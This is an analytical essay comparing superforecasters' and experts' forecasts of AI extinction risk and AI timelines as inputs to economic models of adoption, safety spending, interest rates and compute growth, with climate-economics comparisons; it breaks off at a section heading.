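Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a simple choice. Running an advanced AI for another year raises consumption by a fraction g, but brings a probability δ that humanity dies out. The extra year is worth having as long as

δ · v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population and discounting cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally. Jones values an American's year of life at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today. If AI brings 10% growth, it is worth starting at any yearly risk below 10%/6, or 1.7%. Spread evenly over the century, the two groups' forecasts come to 0.005% and 0.04% a year, so both pass easily.

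But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar means less to them. At a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which Jones takes from a standard family:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, and v reaches 10 only after consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has risen 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

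Jones's richer version is easier to compare with the forecasts, because the whole risk arrives at once when society adopts the AI. Let U₀ be the discounted sum of everyone's future wellbeing without AI, and U₁ the sum with AI if humanity survives. Adoption is worthwhile if (1 − δ)U₁ is larger than U₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

Jones assumes 2% growth without AI and 10% with it, and an effective discount rate of 2%, half of which is ordinary mortality. With today's consumption set to 1, logarithmic utility is 6 + ln c, and its discounted sum at growth rate g is 6/0.02 + g/0.02². This gives 350 without AI and 550 with it, so the highest acceptable risk, δ*, is about 36%. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and the sum is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g). This gives 325 without AI and 342 with it, which lowers δ* to 4.9%.

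The threshold falls so sharply because utility in the second function can't exceed 7, however much people consume, and it is already 6. Ordinary growth would also deliver much of the remaining improvement eventually, so its sum of 325 is already close to the maximum of 350. Even infinite consumption starting tomorrow would add only 25, which justifies at most a 7% risk of losing everything. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, even for people already a thousand times richer than today.

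The table gives the highest acceptable risk for several growth rates. The bottom two rows are Jones's own. The other two put the 2050 growth forecasts of economists and AI specialists under rapid AI progress into the same formula. (Those forecasts were for American GDP, so they only roughly match Jones's consumption per person.)

| Growth with AI | γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
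| 3.5% (economists) | 9.5% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 5.3% (AI specialists) | 18.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

The superforecasters' 0.38% is below every figure in the table. The experts' 3% is low enough to justify using the technology in every row of the first column, but in no row of the last. With γ = 2, it is low enough at the growth rate that AI specialists expect but too high at the rate economists expect, so someone who uses the AI experts' estimate of risk and the economists' estimate of growth should reject the technology.

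At 10% growth, the experts' risk estimate becomes unacceptable once γ exceeds about 2.45, and the superforecasters' once γ exceeds about 6.25. The choice of group changes the decision only when γ is between those values. Clancy's utility function is outside that range because it is logarithmic (γ = 1). With that function, which also values a year of life at 2 instead of 6, the acceptable risk would rise to 57%.

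### Which AI do the forecasts describe?

This comparison is flawed because Jones's δ is the risk from adopting an AI that causes very fast growth, while the XPT's figures are probabilities that AI ends humanity by 2100, whether or not anyone builds such an AI. Superforecasters may have given a low number partly because they doubted that anyone would build one.

The tournament's growth question allows a rough correction. Superforecasters gave a 2.75% chance of a year with 15% growth before 2100, and experts gave 19%. Suppose that any AI able to kill everyone could also have produced such growth, and that extinction and explosive growth are alternative outcomes. Adding the growth and extinction forecasts then gives the chance of an AI this powerful, which is about 3.1% for superforecasters and 22% for experts. Dividing the extinction forecasts by these totals gives the risk of extinction if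 such an AI arrives, which is 12% for superforecasters and 14% for experts.

On this reading, the two groups hardly disagree about Jones's question. Both should reject the AI if γ is 2 or more, even if it would make consumption infinite, and accept it at 10% growth if utility is logarithmic.

The correction combines medians from different questions, and its main assumption may be wrong. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, both the sceptics and the concerned group gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. If the model concerns whether society should adopt AI of that kind, the correction divides both extinction forecasts by about 0.9, which leaves the eightfold gap unchanged. A modeller therefore has to specify what the AI can do before choosing whose extinction forecast to use.

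### Longer lives and a longer future

Faster growth might also bring better medicine. Jones finds that if AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29% with γ = 2 and 26.5% with γ = 3. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, because each one is worth about as much as the last.

A much smaller medical gain would make the experts' 3% extinction risk acceptable. With γ = 3, AI would only need to lower the death rate from 1% to about 0.977%, which adds just over two years to a life expectancy of 100. This assumes that the improvement would happen with AI and not without it. It also assumes a constant birth rate, so the lower death rate permanently raises population growth.

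If AI brings no medical gains, giving more weight to the future instead lowers the acceptable risk. When Jones reduces the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the risk society would accept in exchange for infinite consumption falls to 3.1% with γ = 2 and 0.9% with γ = 3. It approaches zero as the discount rate does, because society would be risking an endless future for a finite improvement.

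The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, which would justify lower thresholds. And the model only compares adopting now with never adopting, though Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study a wider set of outcomes, including an AI that takes control and causes extinction only later. They expect successful AI to raise growth towards the 20–30% a year at which computing power has historically grown. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, growth that fast raises the acceptable risk only to about 6%. Growiec and Prettner similarly conclude that if utility has a ceiling and nobody can remove the risk entirely, society may do best not to build the AI. Without a ceiling, the possible gains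 can outweigh the risk of extinction, though society should still pay a great deal to reduce it.

In both models, the shape of utility matters more than the choice of group. Moving from nearly logarithmic utility to γ = 3 lowers Jones's threshold at 10% growth about 18-fold, while the groups' forecasts differ about eightfold, or hardly at all after the correction for explosive growth. For a modeller who has already settled on a γ between 2 and 3, the uncorrected gap between the groups matters more, because the threshold changes by a factor of only 2.6 within that range.

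### How much should society spend on safety?

The next question takes it for granted that someone will build the AI, and asks what it is worth paying to make it safer. American government agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million. They infer this "value of a statistical life" from what people pay to avoid small risks. Multiplying it by each group's forecast gives the value of removing the whole risk:

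- $10 million × 0.38% = $38,000 per person for superforecasters
- $10 million × 3% = $300,000 per person for experts

American GDP per person is about $85,000, so these amounts equal 45% of a year's output and three and a half years' worth. For comparison, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that covid-19 brought a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, though Jones adds that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

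The multiplication leaves out when extinction might happen. A 40-year-old has perhaps 40 years left, so an extinction in 2090 would do that person almost no harm. It also leaves out how well spending works, since $300,000 is the value of removing the whole risk and there may be no known way to do that. And willingness to pay doesn't rise in proportion to the risk, because someone who gave up a third of their income would miss the next dollar more than someone who gave up a twentieth.

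Jones's model includes all of this. Society has income y and spends x of it on safety for one period of T years. Extinction may then happen, once, at the end of the period. The aim is to choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

where V is the value of the rest of people's lives and β discounts it. The risk falls with spending according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly it does so. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, the period is ten years and γ is 2. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already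 justifies governments in spending much more on preventing catastrophes in general.

Jones chose 1% as a cautious illustration and tried values from 0% to 2%. The superforecasters' estimate is inside that range and the experts' is above it. The table shows the best yearly spending, calculated from Jones's equations, when each group's estimate replaces the 1%.

| Assumptions | Superforecasters | Experts |
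|---|---|---|
| Main case: the whole risk up to 2100 falls at the end of ten years | 5% of GDP | 27% of GDP |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 0 | 18% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, instead of half | 0 | 30% |
| Each group's forecast for 2050, with the risk falling after 20 years | 0 | 11% |

The last row represents the forecasts most accurately. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction before 2050 at only 0.03%, while experts put it at 1.1%. The first row moves the risk for the rest of the century into the next decade, which exaggerates the danger implied by both groups' figures, but much more for superforecasters.

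Superforecasters' numbers produce so many zeros because, in the model, the best amount to spend on safety is zero whenever the first dollar spent is worth less than a dollar of consumption. In the main case this happens when the risk is below about 0.24%, so 0.38% is only slightly above the cut-off. Counting future generations as well, assuming they contain as many people as are alive today and each life is worth twice the average remaining life, would raise the superforecasters' 5% to about 17% but leave the zero in the last row unchanged.

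Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The average is therefore a poor guide for someone with good reason to believe the risk is low.

Here the choice of group matters much more than the shape of utility. In the main case, raising γ from 1 to 3 lowers optimal spending from 6% to 5% of GDP with the superforecasters' estimate and from 31% to 24% with the experts'. Switching from the superforecasters' estimate to the experts' raises it about fivefold in this case, and from zero to a tenth of GDP in another. The shape of utility matters less than in the adoption model because society is giving up some ordinary consumption rather than weighing extinction against enormous wealth, and because Jones fixes the value of life at $10 million whatever the utility function.

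### A model built on one group of specialists

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses expert judgments directly, but they come from a single organisation, the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario. The project offers as an example a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI develops at full speed from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts, a period of about 18 months. Catastrophe here means humans permanently losing control of AI, which is broader than extinction.

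Gan asks whether a regulator could keep the risk below roughly 1% a month without delaying AI by more than a year. In the model, the most advanced AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes about three months even with all of a company's computing power. The research would therefore take at least 17 months, and it fits into the 30 months available only if it is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. In one feasible plan, the company does safety research first and then resumes development. At the lowest research productivity for which this plan works, an 8% chance of catastrophe remains and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

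The XPT's figures would remove most of the problem. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.39, and a 3% chance to one of 0.03, about 45 times smaller. If the danger at every stage shrinks in proportion, the most advanced AI is only 1.25 times as dangerous as the limit allows on the experts' forecast, and about a month of safety research would fix that. On the superforecasters' forecast, the danger never reaches the limit. This holds even if all the risk up to 2100 falls within the 18 months.

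The shape of utility doesn't affect whether Gan's regulator can keep both promises, because the model has no tradeoff between risk and consumption. The result depends almost entirely on whose forecasts are used. The important difference is between the AI Futures Project and everyone else, since the forecasts of the XPT's experts and superforecasters both imply little or no delay.

### What interest rates say about the forecasts

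Investors also bet money on their views about the next 30 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting either explosive growth or extinction should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to pay higher rates.

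Without uncertainty, the formula has the same form as the textbook discount rate for money:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, γ is the same parameter as in Jones's models, and ρ combines impatience with the yearly chance of death. Faster growth raises r, and so does a higher extinction risk, which increases ρ. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

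In a forum post from January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put forecasts into a version of the model that includes uncertainty. They set the yearly chance of transformative AI at 2% at first, rising to 4%, based on estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. They assumed a 15% chance that such an AI would kill everyone and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%. The model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably further away than Cotra thought or the bond market was badly wrong.

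The extinction forecast has little effect on the interest rate in this model. Raising the chance that the AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because savings lose nearly all their value to the saver in either case. The forecast of when transformative AI will arrive has a much larger effect. A 10% chance of arrival by 2043 adds half a percentage point to the rate, and a 45% chance adds three points.

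The XPT's forecasts imply much smaller effects on interest rates than Cotra's. In the most extreme case, savings become worthless as soon as explosive growth or extinction occurs, and the interest rate rises by the yearly chance of either event. Averaged over the century, that is about 0.04 percentage points for superforecasters and 0.31 for experts. The 30-year rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI. Low interest rates are therefore some evidence against very early transformative AI, but they are compatible with both groups' forecasts and can't show which is right.

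The predicted interest rate depends more on the shape of utility than on which group's estimates are used. With ordinary growth of 1.8%, changing γ from 1 to 2 raises the predicted rate by 1.8 points, over six times the gap between the two groups. Using data from many countries, Chow and colleagues estimate that interest rates rise by about half a point for each point of expected growth, which is less than either value of γ implies. Changes in expected growth also explain no more than a tenth of the changes in rates. The link between growth and rates has theoretical exceptions too. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution and push rates down, and if it brings desirable new goods, rich people may still value extra money highly.

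Newer evidence makes interest rates even harder to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term government bond yields fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, whereas the simple theory predicts that yields would rise.

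In a simple model of this kind, the falls would mean that at each release investors cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points, or some combination. Over all 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. If the whole change were in the probability, investors would need to have started with an estimate of at least 2.9% a year, about nine times what the XPT's experts gave for explosive growth and extinction together. Changes this large are hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as that AI might shift income to wealthy people who save more of it, or make the American government more likely to repay its debts.

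American real interest rates have nevertheless risen this decade. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that many estimates of the long-run rate are about one percentage point higher than in 2020. But they found that the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around AI releases. A modeller who treated the overall rise as a sign that investors now expect transformative AI would be attributing it to news that came with falling rates.

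## What happens when each group's forecasts are put into a model of AI arrival?

Some models use trends in spending, hardware and software to calculate when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. In 2023, FRI put the XPT's forecasts of those trends into two such models. Both models produced a far higher probability of TAI by 2070 than the same forecasters gave when FRI asked them about it directly.

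### How the models date TAI

One of the models came from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* dates TAI to the first year in which a developer could afford to train it, which happens when

A · I · F > T

Here, I is the money a developer will spend on its largest training run, in which an AI system learns from data. F is the number of calculations a dollar buys, and A is how much more each calculation achieves because of better algorithms. Their product is the "effective compute" available that year. T is the effective compute TAI requires. Because these quantities are uncertain, the model draws random values for them many times. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of draws in which effective compute exceeds T.

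The other model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, makes the same comparison but takes T from biology. One of Cotra's "biological anchors" is the amount of calculation a human brain does in a lifetime, and another is the amount all animal brains have done during evolution. Cotra used a weighted average of several such guesses.

Epoch AI instead used a method that Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. It starts from a scaling law, a formula for how an AI system's errors shrink as the system grows:

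L = E + 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the average error in predicting the next word of a text, N is the size of the system, D is the amount of text it learned from, and E is the error that no predictor could avoid. As L approaches E, the system's writing becomes harder to tell from a person's. In the model, AI is transformative once a judge would need to read about a scientific paper's worth of text to tell the difference. Epoch AI calls its numbers for this step "highly speculative", and some came from a poll of its staff.

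Growth rates strongly affect the arrival date because they compound. If TAI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as developers have today, it is 40 years away at twofold growth a year and 12 years away at tenfold growth.

### The two groups' inputs

The XPT didn't ask about T, but it did ask how much the largest AI experiment would cost in 2024, 2030 and 2050, and how quickly training image classifiers would become more efficient. In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar (2023) put these forecasts into Epoch AI's model and left the other inputs at their default values.

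| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 23–58% | 41–70% | 62–347% |
| Median year of TAI | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |
| Chance of TAI by 2050 | 38% | 49% | 70% |
| Chance of TAI by 2070 | 53% | 65% | 76% |
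| Chance of TAI by 2100 | 66% | 74% | 80% |

The "experts" come from every field in the tournament, because only five to seven AI specialists answered these questions. About a third of the group worked on neither AI nor existential risk in general. Three days after the results appeared, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made T extremely low in a small percentage of simulations, so the probabilities may be slightly too high.

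Spending growth accounts for most of the difference from the defaults, followed by algorithmic progress. The superforecasters' medians imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, rising from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. Even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, spending passes that level by 2029.

In the team write-ups that Hadshar quotes, forecasters expected slow growth because training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, language models were running short of text to learn from, and technology companies were cutting costs. One team noted that an older and much steeper trend would have required $200 billion for a single experiment by 2023–24, more than even the biggest companies could spend. This was a good argument against that trend, but it did not rule out growth much faster than 11% a year.

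### The same people, asked directly

In the months after the tournament, FRI asked participants how likely transformative AI was by 2070, defining it as world GDP exceeding its previous peak by 15%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports median answers of 3.75% for superforecasters and 16% for experts. The median for the 23 AI specialists among the experts was 15%. The model's probability was 53% with the superforecasters' own forecasts as inputs and 65% with the experts'.

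The simplest explanation is that forecasters don't believe the model. Hadshar thinks they would very likely reject its assumptions, and some teams argued that scaling laws may fail and that powerful AI will need new breakthroughs. In that case the two answers needn't conflict. A superforecaster who thought the model had a 7% chance of being right, and that TAI by 2070 was otherwise impossible, would put the overall chance at 0.07 × 53%, or about 3.7%. An expert would need to give the model a 25% chance to reconcile the two answers.

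But then their spending forecasts don't belong in the model either, because they describe the world the forecasters expect, in which scaling probably disappoints. Some teams pointed out that if scaling works, AI will be worth more and companies will spend more on it. The model needs a forecast of spending in that case, and FRI didn't ask for one. That forecast would presumably have been higher, which would have made the model's dates earlier and the gap with the direct answers wider.

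The definition of TAI also explains part of the gap. The model calculates when a developer could train a very capable AI system, but 15% growth also requires that system to transform the economy, which many economists doubt it would do. A separate survey question covered AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or has a comparably profound effect. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070 and experts 25%. Using these figures instead closes about a fifth of the gap for each group.

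The forecasters' direct answers also differ between the tournament and the survey. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. Assuming a constant hazard between those dates, these answers imply about 50% by 2070, and the experts' answers of 45.5% and 85% imply about 67%. Both results are close to the model's 53% and 65%, and far from the survey's 13% and 25%. Only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, and Bostrom might recognise an AGI that couldn't replace every worker. Still, the gap between the tournament and survey answers seems too large for a difference in wording to explain.

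A more obvious contradiction involves two questions about the same event. The survey asked for the chance of TAI by 2070, and separately for the chance that world GDP would exceed its previous peak by 15% by 2100. The second can't be lower, because it allows 30 more years for the same thing to happen. Yet the medians fell:

| | TAI (15% growth) by 2070 | 15% growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.75% | 3% |
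| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI specialists | 15% | 5% |

Some people must have contradicted themselves by giving a lower probability for 2100 than for 2070. If everyone had given at least as high a probability for 2100, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high too, so comparing medians from different questions can't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" made people think about technology, while the other question made them think about the history of economic growth.

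People's answers also depended on whether they had to state a number. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 38% agreed that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years" (by 2072). Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%.

If the forecasters reject the model, that could explain the whole gap between its output and their direct answers on TAI, but not these contradictions, which don't involve the model. A modeller therefore shouldn't assume that the direct answers are the forecasters' real opinion and that the model merely distorts it.

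### The same exercise with biological anchors

Cotra's model produced a similar mismatch. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports that the superforecasters' median inputs give about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, nine times the probability they gave when asked directly. The same inputs give a median arrival date of about 2090, compared with Cotra's own median of 2050 in the original report and 2040 after a 2022 update.

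The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms. They expected the computing power needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra expected it to halve every 2 to 3.5 years. But they were much more pessimistic about hardware and spending. They expected hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra expected each to take 2.5 years. Some of the hardware difference arises because Cotra allowed for improvements specific to AI chips, while the XPT asked about processors in general.

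The experts' inputs produced similar results, except at the optimistic end of their range. There, the chance of affording enough computing power for TAI by 2050 was 51%, compared with 46% from Cotra's own inputs.

The choice of model affects the arrival date more here than the choice of group. Superforecasters' inputs lead to 2065 in Epoch AI's model and about 2090 in Cotra's, a difference of about 25 years. Replacing the superforecasters' inputs with the experts' in Epoch AI's model changes the date by 13 years. Much of the difference between the models comes from the assumption about T, which neither group forecast.

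### What happened to spending and algorithms

The superforecasters' figure for the largest training run of 2024 was probably already too low when they gave it. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. *Compute (AI Capabilities)*, a research summary, lists higher figures of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which it dates to 2024.

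The same summary cites an Epoch AI finding that the cost of the most advanced training runs has grown 2.4-fold (140%) a year since 2016. Both groups' ranges are far below that. At that rate, a $191 million run would be followed within a year by one costing more than $300 million, the figure the superforecasters' medians imply for 2050. Total computing capacity has also grown, increasing 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

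Epoch AI's defaults were also too low. In October 2023, it raised its range for annual spending growth from 34–91% to 146–246%, along with its estimate of algorithmic progress. The published model's median date is now 2029.

Algorithms improved faster than either group expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, uses John Crox's comparison of earlier forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, 3.6-fold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. Cotra was roughly right about spending and hardware prices, but expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by 30% a year, and it improved by 200%. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's update of Cotra's model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

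The superforecasters' medians can be combined in the same way. Growth of 9% a year in spending, 18% in calculations per dollar and 54% in algorithmic efficiency gives

1.09 × 1.18 × 1.54 ≈ 2.0

so they implied that effective compute would double each year. After four years that is a 16-fold increase, compared with 13,000-fold at the rate in the retrospective. The comparison is a little unfair, because the spending and hardware forecasts are averages up to 2050 and growth could slow later. But it would have to slow dramatically for the averages to come out right.

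The forecasts of algorithmic progress may be less wrong than they look. The XPT asked how much less computing power it would take to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Researchers have already found most of the easy improvements on a task that old, and later work found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. The forecasters could still be right about image classifiers, in which case the mistake was to use their answer as a forecast for the most advanced AI. Cotra made a related mistake by relying on the same kind of data and then lowering the estimated rate of progress further, expecting faster progress on narrow tasks.

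On both spending and algorithms, the experts were closer than the superforecasters but still much too low, as they were on AI benchmarks. These errors don't show that 3.75% was too low for TAI, since bigger training runs don't guarantee 15% growth. But anyone whose low probability depended on spending levelling off should now raise it. Superforecasters do seem to have raised their probability of AGI. Their answers to FRI's spring 2026 survey imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047, compared with 13% by 2070 in the earlier survey, although the two surveys define AGI differently.

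### Two parameters from one group

The table converts each group's chance of TAI by 2070 into a constant annual hazard from 2022.

| Method | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about TAI | 0.08% | 0.36% | 4.6 |
| Own inputs in Epoch AI's model | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.4 |

Using component forecasts instead of a direct answer changes the superforecasters' figure by a factor of 20 and the experts' by a factor of six. With either method, the two groups' figures differ by less than a factor of five. Clancy's model uses 1.6% a year for transformative AI (TAI), which is much higher than the superforecasters' direct answer but matches the result from their component forecasts.

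A modeller can reduce the problem by asking the same people for both the components and the outcome, then showing them where the answers conflict. Some will revise their spending forecast, some will revise their probability of TAI, and some will explain why they distrust the model. Those explanations are useful because the modeller then knows not to put those people's forecasts into the model. The questions should also match the model's inputs. For Epoch AI's model, that means asking about the training of the most advanced AI systems, and about spending if scaling continues to work.

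Direct questions about AI arrival let forecasters account for things the model leaves out, such as a war over Taiwan or a ban on large training runs. Component forecasts are easier to correct, because data on spending and efficiency arrive within a few years. A modeller who used the superforecasters' forecast of 6–11% growth in spending can already replace it with the observed rate, but can update their direct forecast of 3.75% only by asking them again.

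## What has climate economics learned from using experts' probabilities?

Since the 1990s, climate economists have put experts' judgments into models that look a century or more ahead, and their experts disagreed too. They usually want to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American regulators have used it to set fuel economy standards and power plant rules. A rule that costs $100 for each tonne it prevents is worthwhile if the social cost of carbon is $200, but not if it is $50.

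Economists usually calculate the figure with models that link emissions to warming and warming to income. The second link is the damage function, which gives the share of income lost at each temperature. No historical record exists of a world 3°C or 6°C warmer, so somebody has to judge how large the losses would be.

### Nordhaus's survey and the damage function

William Nordhaus was among the first to ask experts about the economic impact of warming. For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), he interviewed 19 natural and social scientists in depth. Their estimates varied enormously, and natural scientists expected far more damage than mainstream economists did.

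The simplest way to include an expert's probability of catastrophe in a damage function is to add the expected loss. If an expert sees a 5% chance that 3°C of warming would destroy a quarter of world income, the modeller adds 5% × 25%, or 1.25% of income, to the ordinary damage at 3°C. If the expert put the chance at 0.5%, the modeller would add only 0.125%. Howard and Sylvan (2016) list Nordhaus's survey among several attempts in the 1990s to use expert opinion to set the uncertain parameters of climate models. Another was Roughgarden and Schneider's *Climate Change Policy*, which deliberately kept the outliers.

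Nordhaus later fitted a damage function to published studies instead. In *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, he and Moffat put the loss at about 2% of income at 3°C of warming and 8% at 6°C. These figures still include a judgment, because they added 25% for kinds of damage that the studies had left out. They found no sign in the studies of a threshold beyond which damage jumps. But *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) objects that such studies typically assume the climate will pass no tipping point before 2100. If so, the studies can't show whether a threshold exists.

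The Institute for Policy Integrity surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. On average, they expected 3°C of warming by 2090 to cost about 10% of GDP, five times Nordhaus and Moffat's estimate, and put the chance of a catastrophic loss at more than 20%.

### From probabilities to a price per tonne

In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) proposed doing without the large models. He asked experts how likely climate change was to make world GDP in 2066 at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% lower than it would otherwise be, if countries took no further steps to cut emissions. He also asked how far emissions growth would have to fall to make a loss of 20% or more very unlikely. The social cost of carbon is then the value of the losses avoided divided by the tonnes of emissions cut.

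Pindyck illustrates this with an imaginary expert who gives a 5% chance to a 20% loss, a 4% chance to a 50% loss, and the remaining 91% to losses of 10% or less. The expected loss in 2066 is 5.1% of GDP, and removing the two worst outcomes lowers it to 2.3%. Added up over all future years and discounted at 4%, the avoided losses are worth $89 trillion. Avoiding them means changing emissions growth from 2% a year to −2%, which saves 1.1 trillion tonnes (discounted in the same way). The result is

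$89 trillion / 1.1 trillion tonnes ≈ $81 per tonne

With the other inputs fixed, this figure is proportional to the chance of the two worst outcomes. If the expert halved their estimate of that chance from 9% to 4.5%, the $81 would halve too. If two groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of ten, the carbon prices calculated from them would differ by the same factor.

Pindyck invited 6,833 researchers who had published highly cited work on climate change, and about 1,000 replied. After discarding unusable answers and the most extreme ones, he had 534 responses. Together, these implied about a 26% chance that climate change would reduce GDP by at least 20% by 2066. A loss of that size is a much milder catastrophe than the XPT's. Pindyck told respondents to assume 2% yearly growth without climate change, so even after a 20% loss the world economy would be more than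 twice as large as in 2016.

### Which group was more worried?

Pindyck first calculated a separate figure for each respondent. These averaged $316 a tonne for climate scientists and $174 for economists. He then combined the answers within each group and fitted a probability curve to them. He tried three types of curve, which differ mainly in how quickly the probability falls as losses get larger.

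| Method | Economists | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Average of individual results | $174 | $316 |
| One curve per group, probability falls fast | $149 | $200 |
| One curve per group, intermediate | $262 | $260 |
| One curve per group, probability falls slowly | $348 | $270 |

With the last curve, the economists' figure is higher than the climate scientists'. All three curves fit the economists' answers about equally well, so the survey gives little reason to prefer one. Yet the choice of curve changes the economists' figure by a factor of 2.3, more than the gap between the two groups in the first row.

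The economists' price was higher than the climate scientists', at $348 against $270, even though the climate scientists were more worried about the climate. Pindyck's group calculations used each group's own average discount rate and emissions forecasts, whereas his individual calculations used the same discount rate and the same forecast of emissions growth without new policies for everyone. Economists expected emissions to grow more slowly without new policies, so fewer tonnes had to be cut to avoid a catastrophe, and each tonne was worth more. If the climate scientists' answers on these points are replaced with the economists', Pindyck's formula raises the climate scientists' price to about $560.

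Removing extreme answers also had a large effect. Pindyck had already dropped people whose answers to either of two questions on GDP losses fell outside the 5th to 95th percentiles. Narrowing the cutoffs to the 10th and 90th percentiles lowered the range for all respondents from $209–295 to $147–243. Among people who rated their confidence in their probabilities at 3 or more out of 5, it lowered the range from $108–138 to $67–86, although it removed only 18 of 230 people.

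Pindyck concludes that the social cost of carbon is about $80 a tonne if we trim the outliers and give more weight to economists and confident respondents, and about $200 if we treat all the experts equally. Both are well above the roughly $40 the US government was using. The comparison is a little loose, because Pindyck's figures are averages over a huge cut in emissions and the government's is for one extra tonne.

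I see little reason to prefer the $80 estimate. The confident respondents expected about the same loss as everyone else in the most likely case but gave lower probabilities of extreme losses, and nothing in the survey shows that they were right to do so. The full sample may also be biased, since only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and Pindyck suspects that those with strong views were more likely to reply.

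### Testing experts on questions with known answers

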